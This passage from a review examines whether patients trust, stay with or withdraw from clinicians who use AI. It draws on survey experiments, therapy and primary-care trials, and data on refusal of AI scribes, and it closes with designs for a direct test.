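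### Who appears to make the decision

*More AI, Less Care-Seeking?* (Jiang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment that varied both the kind of AI a doctor used and how much the doctor left to it. The 2,790 participants, all adults in China, imagined seeing a family doctor with 15 years' experience about a persistent headache. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they were to continue being treated by this doctor.

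| What the doctor did | General-purpose LLM | Medical LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Relied only on personal experience, without AI | 5.94 | 5.94 |
| Used AI to organise records or flag abnormal results | 5.24 | 5.58 |
| Considered the AI's suggestion but checked it | 5.19 | 5.38 |
| Followed the AI completely | 4.16 | 4.66 |

Willingness hardly changed when the AI suggested a diagnosis instead of giving clerical help, as long as the doctor checked the suggestion. When the doctor did not check it, willingness fell by 1.0 points with the general-purpose LLM and 0.7 with the medical one, equivalent to about 0.7 and 0.5 points on a five-point scale.

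This is some of the best evidence that people value a doctor's independent judgment. But a doctor who announced that she would completely follow a colleague's plan might lose patients too, and no version of the case tested that. The first drop in the table is also hard to interpret, because the doctor without AI had explicitly chosen not to use it. If refusing AI raises ratings by itself, as it seemed to in the US, the table overstates how much lower ratings would be for a doctor who uses AI than for one who doesn't mention it.

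Participants' answers also varied more around the average for the doctor who followed the general-purpose LLM completely (standard deviation 1.90) than for the doctor without AI (1.15). Some participants evidently minded that reliance on AI a great deal and others very little.

Some of the regression results in the article's text don't match its table, though the averages above are consistent with it. The participants were also unusual in that their average age was about 30, more than four in five had a degree, and many received the survey link from someone they knew.

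*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two German experiments in which participants, 489 in the first and 570 in the second, imagined four eye appointments. In some versions, AI only highlighted features in the retinal images. In others, it also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision.

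In the first experiment, trust in the decision averaged 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis. A similar gap appeared in the second experiment when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, but not when the doctor assessed the images first. In written comments, participants worried that a wrong AI output would bias the doctor's judgment.

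In other words, members of the public worried about anchoring. There is only weak evidence that clinicians make fewer mistakes when they answer before seeing the AI's answer, but working in that order may help keep patients' trust if patients know about it.

In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 62.8% of 524 US adults said they would most trust a doctor who diagnosed a complex case without AI. Another 26.7% chose a doctor who decided first and then consulted AI, and 7.8% chose AI first with a doctor checking. Nearly all (93.9%) said that training doctors in AI's limits and errors was at least "very important" to their trust. Hospitals could already advertise such training, but no known clinical trial has shown that it helps doctors resist wrong AI advice.

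### What ratings of strangers leave out

Participants in these experiments judged fictional doctors from a few lines of text. Patients who have seen the same doctor for ten years know how she has treated them, so one sentence saying she uses AI may not change their trust in her much.

For *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust* (2024), Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues recruited 398 current and former patients from a Dutch university hospital's patient panel. In 2019, the participants read about a fictional doctor's care of either a baby who might have sepsis or an adult with arthritis. Half of the participants in each case read that the doctor had used AI-based decision support. This made no significant difference to overall trust. In the sepsis case, median ratings of the doctor's competence were 5.6 out of 7 with the software and 5.8 without it. In the arthritis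 case, both were 6.0.

In the sepsis case, women rated the doctor's competence and integrity lower when the doctor used the software. That result came from one of several subgroup analyses, so it needs to be replicated. The study predates ChatGPT, and with only about 100 people in each group, it could also have been too small to detect a modest drop in trust.

The experiments also made AI hard to overlook. The advertisements differed in only one statement, so participants may have wondered why a doctor would choose to advertise AI. In a clinic, how long patients waited and whether the doctor listened also compete for their attention.

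No visit took place, so participants who gave a low rating did not have to find another doctor or wait longer for an appointment. Only attendance records can show whether a half-point drop in willingness to book means that many people felt slightly less keen but would have gone anyway, or that a few would have avoided the doctor altogether.

### Trusting advice and following it

People seem less willing to reject advice they have already received than to reject a doctor they have never met. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026), 1,185 US adults read six cases, such as one about whether to have a biopsy for possible lung cancer. The recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor with a risk calculator or a doctor with AI.

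AI clearly lowered trust. Compared with a doctor using the calculator, the odds that participants agreed, rather than disagreed, that they trusted the recommendation were 41% lower for a doctor using AI and 35% higher for a doctor alone. For example, if 86% of participants who either agreed or disagreed trusted the recommendation from a doctor using the calculator, about 78% would trust it from a doctor using AI and 89% from a doctor alone.

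Intentions to follow the recommendation differed much less than trust did. The odds of being likely, rather than unlikely, to follow it were 16% lower with AI than with the calculator. They were also 12% lower with the doctor alone than with the calculator, though that difference could be due to chance. Intentions were therefore almost the same with AI as with the doctor alone, despite the large gap in trust. In the first German experiment, a diagnosis suggested by AI also lowered trust, but the small drop in willingness to follow the advice (5.42 against 5.62 out of 7) could be due to chance.

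One possible reason is that a patient who may have lung cancer has a strong motive to accept a biopsy whoever recommends it, while someone looking at an advertisement can pick another doctor. Part of the gap in trust may also come from the survey's definitions, where participants read that risk calculators can easily explain their predictions and that AI can't always do so.

### A choice between visits

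Asking people to choose between medical visits can show what they would give up to have a clinician involved, which ratings do not show. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to make six choices, each between two visits for a rash. In every visit, a booth photographed the rash and an AI proposed a diagnosis. The visits differed in six features, including whether a clinician was present.

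| Feature | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing the visit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
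| FDA approval | No approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 |

Respondents were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit with a clinician than one without. Bracic and colleagues write "18.4% more likely", but the figure is a difference between two probabilities. Respondents chose one visit from every pair, and about half of all visits included a clinician, so they must have chosen about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without. In relative terms, visits with a clinician were about 45% more likely to be chosen.

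Even that understates the preference, because in about half of the pairs both visits had a clinician or neither did, so participants could not choose between them on that basis. When only one visit had a clinician, participants would have chosen it about 68% of the time. In the remaining 32%, something else about the other visit must have mattered more.

AI performance had the largest effect, partly because the lowest level was an AI known to be worse than a general practitioner, and few people would want a diagnosis from one. Improving the AI from as good as a general practitioner to better than a specialist added only 13.4 points, less than a clinician's presence added. Whether performance or a clinician's presence matters more therefore depends on how good the AI already is.

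Evidence of accuracy also persuaded people in an earlier experiment, *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*. Overall, 52.9% of participants chose a human doctor and 47.1% chose an AI clinic. The odds of choosing the AI clinic were 48% higher among those whose doctor told them that studies had proven the AI more accurate than specialists. Bracic and colleagues point out that patients seldom get this information in real care. Their own experiment can't show how many people would have avoided AI if they could, because every visit in it used AI.

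### Messages drafted by AI

Knowing that AI was used does much less damage when patients can judge the result for themselves. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a US health system's patient advisory committee. Participants read replies to three patient messages, about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. An LLM or a human wrote each reply, which came with a note naming AI as the author, a note naming a human, or no note. Some notes were false, which separated the effect of the note from the effect of the text.

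Participants rated replies written by an LLM higher than those written by humans, by 0.30 points out of 5 for satisfaction and 0.43 for feeling cared for. A note naming AI as the author lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a note naming a human, and by 0.09 compared with no note. Of those who saw the AI note, 78% were satisfied, compared with 81% of those who saw no note. The AI note had a similar effect on both kinds of reply, so an AI-written reply with that note would still have scored about 0.2 points higher for satisfaction than a human-written reply with no note.

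The effect of the label did not clearly vary with the seriousness of the message, even when the subject was possible cancer. The participants were volunteers on an advisory committee and more educated than the members who did not reply, so other patients might react more strongly. The findings also may not apply to diagnosis, because patients can tell whether a reply is clear and kind but usually not whether a scan reading is correct.

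### Does a clinician's presence mean a right to override?

When patients discuss AI at length, they tend to describe it as the doctor's tool. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 Belgian patients with prostate cancer and spoke to 16 in interviews and focus groups. Patients wanted a doctor to be responsible for the decision, and one said, "There has to be a physician behind it." They were also less willing to forgive an AI's error than a doctor's. In the survey, 45.1% were willing to have AI used in their own diagnosis, 45.1% were unsure and 9.8% were unwilling.

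*Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (Stroud, Minteer and colleagues, 2025) reports similar views from online focus groups with 42 US patients, who were generally favourable towards doctors using AI as a tool.

These patients would probably support a doctor's right to override, but no known experiment has tested whether that right affects trust. None appears to have told some patients that their doctor may override the AI and others that she may not, or to have shown patients a doctor who disagrees with it. The closest studies leave the question open:

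- In the choice experiment, participants knew only whether a clinician was present. They may have wanted someone to examine the rash or answer questions.
- The Chinese doctor who checked the AI's suggestion thought it made sense, and the one who followed it completely had chosen to do so.
- The German cases deliberately left out whether the AI and the doctor agreed.
- Mock jurors have read about doctors who rejected AI advice, but they were judging liability after an injury.

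A clinician's presence is therefore only indirect evidence that patients value override rights.

Patients might like that doctors can override AI but feel uneasy when a doctor does so. Suppose the doctor tells the seventy-year-old man that the software reads his ECG as atrial fibrillation and that she disagrees. He may be reassured that she looked for herself, or worry that she missed something the software found. In interviews for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, people often trusted their doctor more when an AI tool they had consulted themselves reached the same conclusion. Disagreement could lower their trust, even when the doctor is right.

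### Whether to tell patients

The main argument for disclosure is respect for patients' choice. Patients who object to AI can ask for a reading without it, or look for another doctor, only if they know it is being used. In Stroud and colleagues' focus groups, 28 of 42 patients said it was important to be told about every use of AI in their care. Cavalier and colleagues add that doctors already have more power than patients and should not increase it by hiding where information came from. On this view, a small loss of satisfaction does not justify hiding the use of AI.

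The main argument against telling patients about every tool is that it may alarm them about software that makes no difference to their treatment. In the advertising study, even administrative AI lowered willingness to book by 0.29 points. A poster saying that a clinic uses AI for paperwork could harm a man with palpitations more than the software would, if it led him to avoid the clinic. Cavalier and colleagues also cite the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby, who argues that a bare notice means little to patients, while a full account of the technology and its risks may overwhelm them.

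The case for disclosure is weakest for software that schedules appointments and strongest when AI proposes a diagnosis or treatment, because a patient may reasonably want to know how the doctor reached her decision. The focus groups likewise stressed disclosure where AI is critical to the doctor's decision. A clinic could tell every patient about tools that propose diagnoses or treatments and list the rest for anyone who asks. Cavalier and colleagues also consider letting each patient choose how much to hear, which they find ethically reasonable but hard to arrange.

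Letting individual doctors decide whether to tell patients they use AI would penalise the candid ones. In both US experiments with fictional doctors, the doctor who mentioned AI was rated lower than the one who said nothing, and the ratings did not depend on which doctor gave better care. A disclosure rule that applied to all doctors would remove the advantage of saying nothing.

The most comforting wording for a disclosure isn't always the most accurate. When Cavalier and colleagues asked participants to rank five disclosure statements, a third put the most popular one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." This statement avoids the term AI and credits the doctor with writing a message that she may only have approved. The German results suggest that patients would also like to hear that their doctor examined the scan before seeing the AI's answer.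 A clinic can honestly tell them this only if its software hides the AI's answer until the doctor has examined the scan.

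## Whether patients withdraw from care

Lower ratings of doctors who use AI would matter most if they led patients to avoid, interrupt or leave care. Much of the evidence is still about what people say they would do. Most studies that followed real patients either tested AI that did something other than advise a clinician or hid the AI from the patient.

### Intentions to leave therapy

The strongest stated objections to AI come from psychotherapy. Sidney Shaw and Darin Bell asked 201 adults, with an average age of 43, whether they would accept and continue therapy in five imagined situations. In four of them, the therapist used AI, openly or in secret, to improve what they said or wrote to the patient. Psychiatric News' August 2026 summary, *For Psychotherapy Patients, No AI Is Better Than Any AI*, gives the average acceptability of therapy without AI and the drop in each of the other situations.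 The scores below are calculated from those figures.

| Situation | Acceptability (1 to 7) | Difference from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.57 | |
| Disclosed AI, text chat | 3.68 | −2.89 |
| Disclosed AI, video or phone session | 3.48 | −3.09 |
| Covert AI, video or phone session | 1.92 | −4.65 |
| Covert AI, text chat | 1.77 | −4.80 |

Willingness to continue therapy followed a similar pattern and was lowest when the therapist used AI covertly.

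These effects are very large. Disclosed AI use lowered the average by about half the scale, whereas mentioning AI for treatment in a family doctor's advertisement lowered willingness to book by about an eighth of its scale. The effect is probably larger in therapy because conversation is a large part of what patients come for. A patient can think of an ECG program as a tool the doctor consults, but an AI that shapes the therapist's sentences may seem to replace the person the patient wanted to talk to. People who already knew therapy chatbots reacted slightly better to disclosed AI, though the overall pattern held across demographic groups and levels of experience with therapy.

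Unlike the others, the covert scores measure how people might react on finding out about the AI, because participants knew the therapist was using it and the patient in the story did not. A patient whose therapist never mentions the AI has no reason to leave over it, so secret use might cause no departures for months and then a sudden loss of trust if patients find out.

Participants were members of the public rather than people in treatment, and a low score had no consequences for them. The experiment varied how the therapist used AI and whether the patient knew about it, but not whether the therapist could reject the AI's suggestions.

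### Attendance in real therapy

In two studies of real patients, by contrast, attendance was better where AI supported the treatment. But the AI served a different purpose in each, and neither study shows that AI caused the better attendance.

*Effects of an Artificial Intelligence Platform for Behavioral Interventions on Depression* (Sadeh-Sharvit, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 47 adults at a community clinic in Missouri. All had been referred with depression or anxiety for individual cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment that includes practical exercises. For 23, the therapist used a platform from Eleos Health that transcribed each session, gave the therapist feedback on her use of established techniques and drafted her notes. The other 24 had the clinic's usual therapy.

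Over the first two months, patients in the AI group attended an average of 5.24 sessions, compared with 3.14 in the usual-care group. That is 67% more, although the paper's discussion describes the AI group's average as twice as high. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their therapy (4.50 and 4.43 out of 5).

Therapists chose which group to join, which undermines the randomisation. The six who chose the platform may have been keener, better organised or more willing to book weekly appointments than the eight who did not. An average of 3.14 sessions in two months is about one every three weeks, so part of the gap could reflect how often therapists offered appointments rather than how often patients missed them. With so few therapists, two or three unusually good at keeping patients could also have produced much of the difference.

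Some patients also seem to be missing from the averages. No whole number of sessions divided by 23 patients gives an average of 5.24, and none divided by 24 gives 3.14. The lowest attendance in either group was one session, so the missing patients may have been those who never came.

The trial also illustrates how a withdrawal count can miss patients who stop coming to therapy without formally withdrawing. According to Sadeh-Sharvit, no patient withdrew from the study, but at least one patient in each group attended only one session in two months, and 15 of the 47 (32%) did not provide clinical outcomes.

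The clinic approached 72 people for the trial, and 25 did not join. Some of those 25 may have disliked the idea of software listening to their therapy. The results therefore describe attendance only among people who agreed to take part knowing that software might listen. Two members of the research team, including Sadeh-Sharvit, worked for Eleos.

The larger study, Rollwage (2025), *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, followed 244 patients in group CBT at five services of Britain's National Health Service. The services offered everyone an app called Limbic Care for use between sessions. Clinicians assigned exercises, and the app's chatbot, based on GPT-4, took patients through them. The app was used by 150 patients, and the other 94 did the exercises on ordinary worksheets.

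The dropout rate was 23 percentage points lower among app users, and the share of sessions that patients missed or cancelled at the last minute was 15 points lower. After adjustment for symptoms and some personal characteristics, app users attended about 1.7 more sessions.

Patients chose whether to use the app, and more motivated patients may have been more likely both to download it and to keep attending. The analysis adjusted for depression and anxiety scores, gender and sexual orientation, but not for motivation.

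The timing of the offer creates a second problem. Clinicians were trained to offer the app in the first group session, and the study counted patients as app users only if they downloaded and used it. Patients who dropped out right after that session had little time to start using it, so many of the earliest dropouts would have been counted in the worksheet group, whatever their reason for leaving. This could lower the dropout rate among app users even if the app had no effect.

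The same problem affects the finding that patients who completed more exercises in the app attended more sessions. The app may have kept them in therapy, but patients who stayed longer also had more weeks in which to do exercises. Use of the app fell from 119 of the 150 users in the first week to 29 in the sixth. A randomised trial could avoid both problems by offering the app to half of the patients and counting everyone offered it, whether or not they used it.

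Limbic paid for the study. Rollwage and three colleagues worked for the company and held shares in it, and two other team members were its paid consultants.

These results do not contradict Shaw and Bell, because neither product supplied the therapist's words. The Eleos platform provided comments on sessions afterwards, and Limbic Care helped with homework. The studies also did not test a right to override AI. Therapists could treat patients as they thought best with or without the Eleos platform, and Limbic Care gave clinicians no diagnosis or treatment advice to override.

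The 94 patients without the app attended the same groups as the app users, which shows that someone can go without AI and still receive treatment.

### Satisfaction and follow-up in Kenya

The 2026 trial of AI Consult at Penda Health is more relevant to this question because the AI advised clinicians, who were free to reject its advice. Agweyu and colleagues also measured patients' satisfaction and reported how many left the study.

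Research assistants interviewed 826 patients on the day of their visit. The median satisfaction score was 4 in both groups, and the odds of high satisfaction were almost identical (odds ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.49). Nearly all patients (95%) thought the consultation was the right length. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the AI did not make visits noticeably longer, although it had seemed to during the earlier rollout.

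The numbers who left the study or could not be reached were small:

| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients seen | 4,888 | 4,814 |
| Withdrew from the study | 4 (0.08%) | 7 (0.15%) |
| Lost to follow-up | 61 (1.25%) | 29 (0.60%) |

Too few patients withdrew to compare the groups. Loss to follow-up was about twice as common in the AI group, a difference of 0.65 percentage points. If each patient were an independent case, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 1,000 trials.

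But the patients were not independent, because the trial randomly assigned clinical officers and each officer saw about 94 patients. Patients of the same officer tend to resemble one another. They may live in the same area, for example, or have the same unreliable phone network. This similarity reduces the information in the sample by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

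Here m is the number of patients per officer, and ρ measures how alike the patients of one officer are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). If ρ were only 0.02, the design effect would be about 2.9, and the difference would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 when they planned the trial. With that value, the difference would still be hard to attribute to chance, but they chose it for treatment failure, and phone contact may cluster more strongly by officer.

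The uneven mix of clinics, which probably distorted the raw treatment-failure rates, could also have produced part of this gap. Zimmerman supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group. Suppose researchers failed to reach 3% of patients there and 0.5% everywhere else. The AI group would then lose about 1.1% of its patients and the control group 0.7%, even if the software had no effect. A proper comparison would adjust for clinic and officer, as the trial did for treatment failure.

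Even a real difference would not show that patients had left Penda, because the withdrawals were from the research. Research assistants phoned participants 3 and 14 days after the visit and kept trying those who did not answer, so the count covers only people they never reached. A patient could answer both calls and still have decided never to return to the clinic.

Patients had little opportunity to react to the AI because they never saw its interface and did not know which group their officer was in. When patients in both groups gave consent, the researchers told them that an AI tool would assist clinicians, so comparing the groups cannot show how this information affected them. The equal satisfaction scores suggest that AI working in the background did not make patients less satisfied with the visit, but they might feel differently if the officer told them she was following or overriding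 its advice.

Of the 10,913 eligible patients, 322 (3.0%) declined consent. Some may have declined because they objected to the AI when they heard about it, and others because they did not want to spend time on research.

A few patients changed clinicians. The trial excluded 306 patients because they had seen officers from both groups. Agweyu and colleagues list shift changes, follow-up reviews, and patients' preferences as explanations for such deviations, but they do not report how many patients had asked for a different clinician, or why.

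The trial's main outcome does not measure withdrawal either. It counted a patient who came back with unresolved symptoms as a treatment failure, even though her return is a sign that she had stayed with the clinic. It would also count treatment as a success if a patient recovered but disliked the clinic and planned to go elsewhere next time.

### Refusing an AI note-taker

AI note-taking provides more evidence of what patients do when someone asks their permission. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, but it usually doesn't support clinical decisions. Kaiser Permanente's *AI assists in medical visit note taking* explains that its scribe makes no decisions or recommendations about care. Patients who refuse a scribe are therefore refusing to have AI listen, rather than refusing its advice, so the figures may not apply to software that proposes a diagnosis.

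Refusal rates for AI scribes probably understate how many patients would refuse AI that supports diagnosis or treatment. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 patients of a New York health system who had experience with AI scribes. While 63% were comfortable with AI writing routine notes, only 43% were comfortable with AI support for treatment plans and 30% for diagnosis.

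Agreement also depended on how much patients were told about the scribe. After a brief description, 84 of the 103 agreed to its use (82%). When the description added details of the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved, 57 agreed (55%). One patient objected to a for-profit company's involvement and wrote, "I would never see a doctor who uses this," but this was one person's stated intention in a paid survey.

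In practice, recorded refusals seem to be much rarer. Lawrence and colleagues cite a refusal rate below 0.5% at Kaiser Permanente, where 7,260 physicians used an AI scribe in about 2.5 million patient encounters between October 2023 and December 2024. The rate seems to be per encounter, not per patient, so a patient who refused at four visits could be counted four times. A rate of 0.5% across 2.5 million encounters would mean 12,500 refusals.

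The other available figures are based on very different groups. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports an August 2025 survey of British general practitioners. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* describes a small pilot by two residents in palliative medicine. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* covers a pilot among advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners.

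| Source | Denominator | Result | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence and colleagues, brief description | 103 patients | 19 did not agree (18%) | Survey answers |
| Lawrence and colleagues, fuller description | 103 patients | 46 did not agree (45%) | Survey answers |
| Kaiser Permanente, cited by Lawrence and colleagues | Apparently encounters | Under 0.5% refused | Refusals at real visits |
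| *Ambient AI in primary care* | 141 GPs who used a scribe | 10% of patients or fewer declined | GPs' own reports |
| *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* | 21 requests | None refused | Refusals at real visits |
| *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers* | 8,100 visits | No scribe at 2,697 (33%) | Non-use for any reason |

Small samples can easily miss refusals. If 13% of palliative care patients would refuse a scribe, 21 requests would produce no refusals about one time in 20.

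The last row shows that clinicians did not use the scribe in a third of visits. Neither the institution nor the software company recorded why, so the figure does not measure how many patients refused it. Individual clinicians used it in 30% to 89% of their visits, which suggests their own habits mattered a great deal.

Clinicians also influence the recorded refusal rate by choosing whom to ask. Some clinicians interviewed by Lawrence and colleagues relied on a "gut feeling" to pick out patients who would not like the scribe. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* found that some physicians did not mention the scribe in some visits. Suppose a doctor asks patients at 700 of 1,000 visits, and 4 refuse. Her recorded refusal rate is 0.6%. If 100 of the patients she did not ask would have refused, the rate across all visits would have been about 10%.

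Other patients never get a chance to refuse. Only 89 of the 141 British GPs with a scribe (63%) routinely asked for consent. Official rules vary too, according to *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a review of guidance on AI scribes. An Australian national body allows clinics to inform patients with a poster in the waiting room, while a checklist from the Canadian province of Saskatchewan calls for express written consent. A clinic that relies on a poster may record almost no refusals because it doesn't ask patients for consent.

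Clear information would not persuade every patient. Some respondents in *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* opposed the use of AI in all circumstances. The study recommends that clinics monitor opt-outs over time, which would show whether refusals rise as patients learn more.

### When refusing the AI affects care

A patient who refuses an AI scribe can usually still see the doctor. KFF Health News' *Can I Opt Out of Having My Doctor Take Notes With AI?* tells patients that their clinician will probably go back to taking notes by hand.

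Whether patients withdraw from care over an AI scribe depends on whether the doctor will work without it. In New Atlas' *AI medical scribe consent raises patient rights concerns*, a writer describes declining a scribe and being told that the doctor would not hold the consultation without one. The campaign group Digital Rights Watch claims that other people have lost access to care for the same reason, and wants patients to have a legal right to refuse scribes. Neither account includes a count, so it is unclear how common this is. Clinic records might also list such a case as a cancelled appointment, which would hide that the patient had wanted to be seen.

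Patients may also stay in care but withhold information. In the New York survey, 35% said they would be more likely to censor what they said about mental health if a scribe was listening, 41% about sexual health and 52% about illegal activity. Attendance figures would not show this, but a doctor who does not know that her patient uses cocaine may misjudge the cause of his palpitations. Patients can also ask the doctor to switch the scribe off partway through a visit, which would not show up in a record of consent taken at the start.

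### What a direct test would measure

A direct test would have to vary both whether patients know that AI advises their clinician and whether the clinician can override it. Forbidding doctors to reject wrong advice would be unsafe in real care, so researchers could instead compare clinics where a doctor can override alone with clinics where a second clinician must approve the override. If that cannot be done safely either, they could vary only what patients are told. All clinicians would be free to override, and a randomly chosen half of the patients would read a sentence saying so.

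The sentence tests only whether patients are more likely to stay when they know about the override right. The comparison of clinics also includes the rule's effects on care itself, such as delays while a doctor waits for approval, which could drive away patients who had never heard of the rule.

The researchers would then need to record several kinds of event separately:

| Event | What to record | What could be mistaken for it |
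|---|---|---|
| Opting out of the AI | Whether the patient asked for care without it, and whether the visit went ahead | Refusing the visit |
| Cancellation or missed appointment | Who cancelled, and whether the patient booked again | A cancellation by the clinic |
| Return visit | Whether the clinician had asked the patient to come back | A return because treatment failed |
| Transfer | Whether the patient moved to another clinician, another clinic or no care at all | A move to another town or a change of insurance |

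Return visits indicate whether patients are withdrawing from care only if the patients have a reason to return. The seventy-year-old man on an anticoagulant needs monitoring, so a six-month absence would be a warning sign. Someone who came in with a sore throat and didn't return may have recovered.

Trials need to record a reason for every event, and patients may be more candid with an interviewer who does not work for the clinic. The records should also show when patients change their minds. *Documented patient consent for ambient video monitoring technologies in an academic hospital* analysed consent records that listed revoked consent separately from acceptance. Acceptance was very high overall, but Black patients had lower adjusted odds of accepting than White patients. A trial that reported only an overall opt-out rate could miss such a difference. The same analysis found that missing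 or unobtainable consent among older patients affected the apparent link between age and acceptance, so a blank entry should not count as a refusal.

Even complete clinic records leave out people who hear about the AI and never book. To count them, researchers need a list of everyone who might have come. Breast screening programmes that invite women to appointments have such a list and can count those who do not attend. A programme could randomly vary whether the invitation mentions that AI helps read the images and whether it adds that a radiologist can overrule the AI, then compare attendance at that appointment and at the next round. The Swedish screening trial's cancer detection rates cannot show whether the AI kept women away, because they cover only women who had mammograms.

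The test would have to be large, because departures caused by AI may be rare compared with departures for other reasons. Suppose 5% of patients leave a practice within a year anyway, and telling them about AI raises this to 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, researchers would need about 8,150 patients per group, or about 12,200 per group with the design effect of 1.5 that the Kenyan trial assumed. Recruiting them at that trial's rate would take about seven months, and researchers would then have to follow each patient for a year instead of the trial's 14 days.
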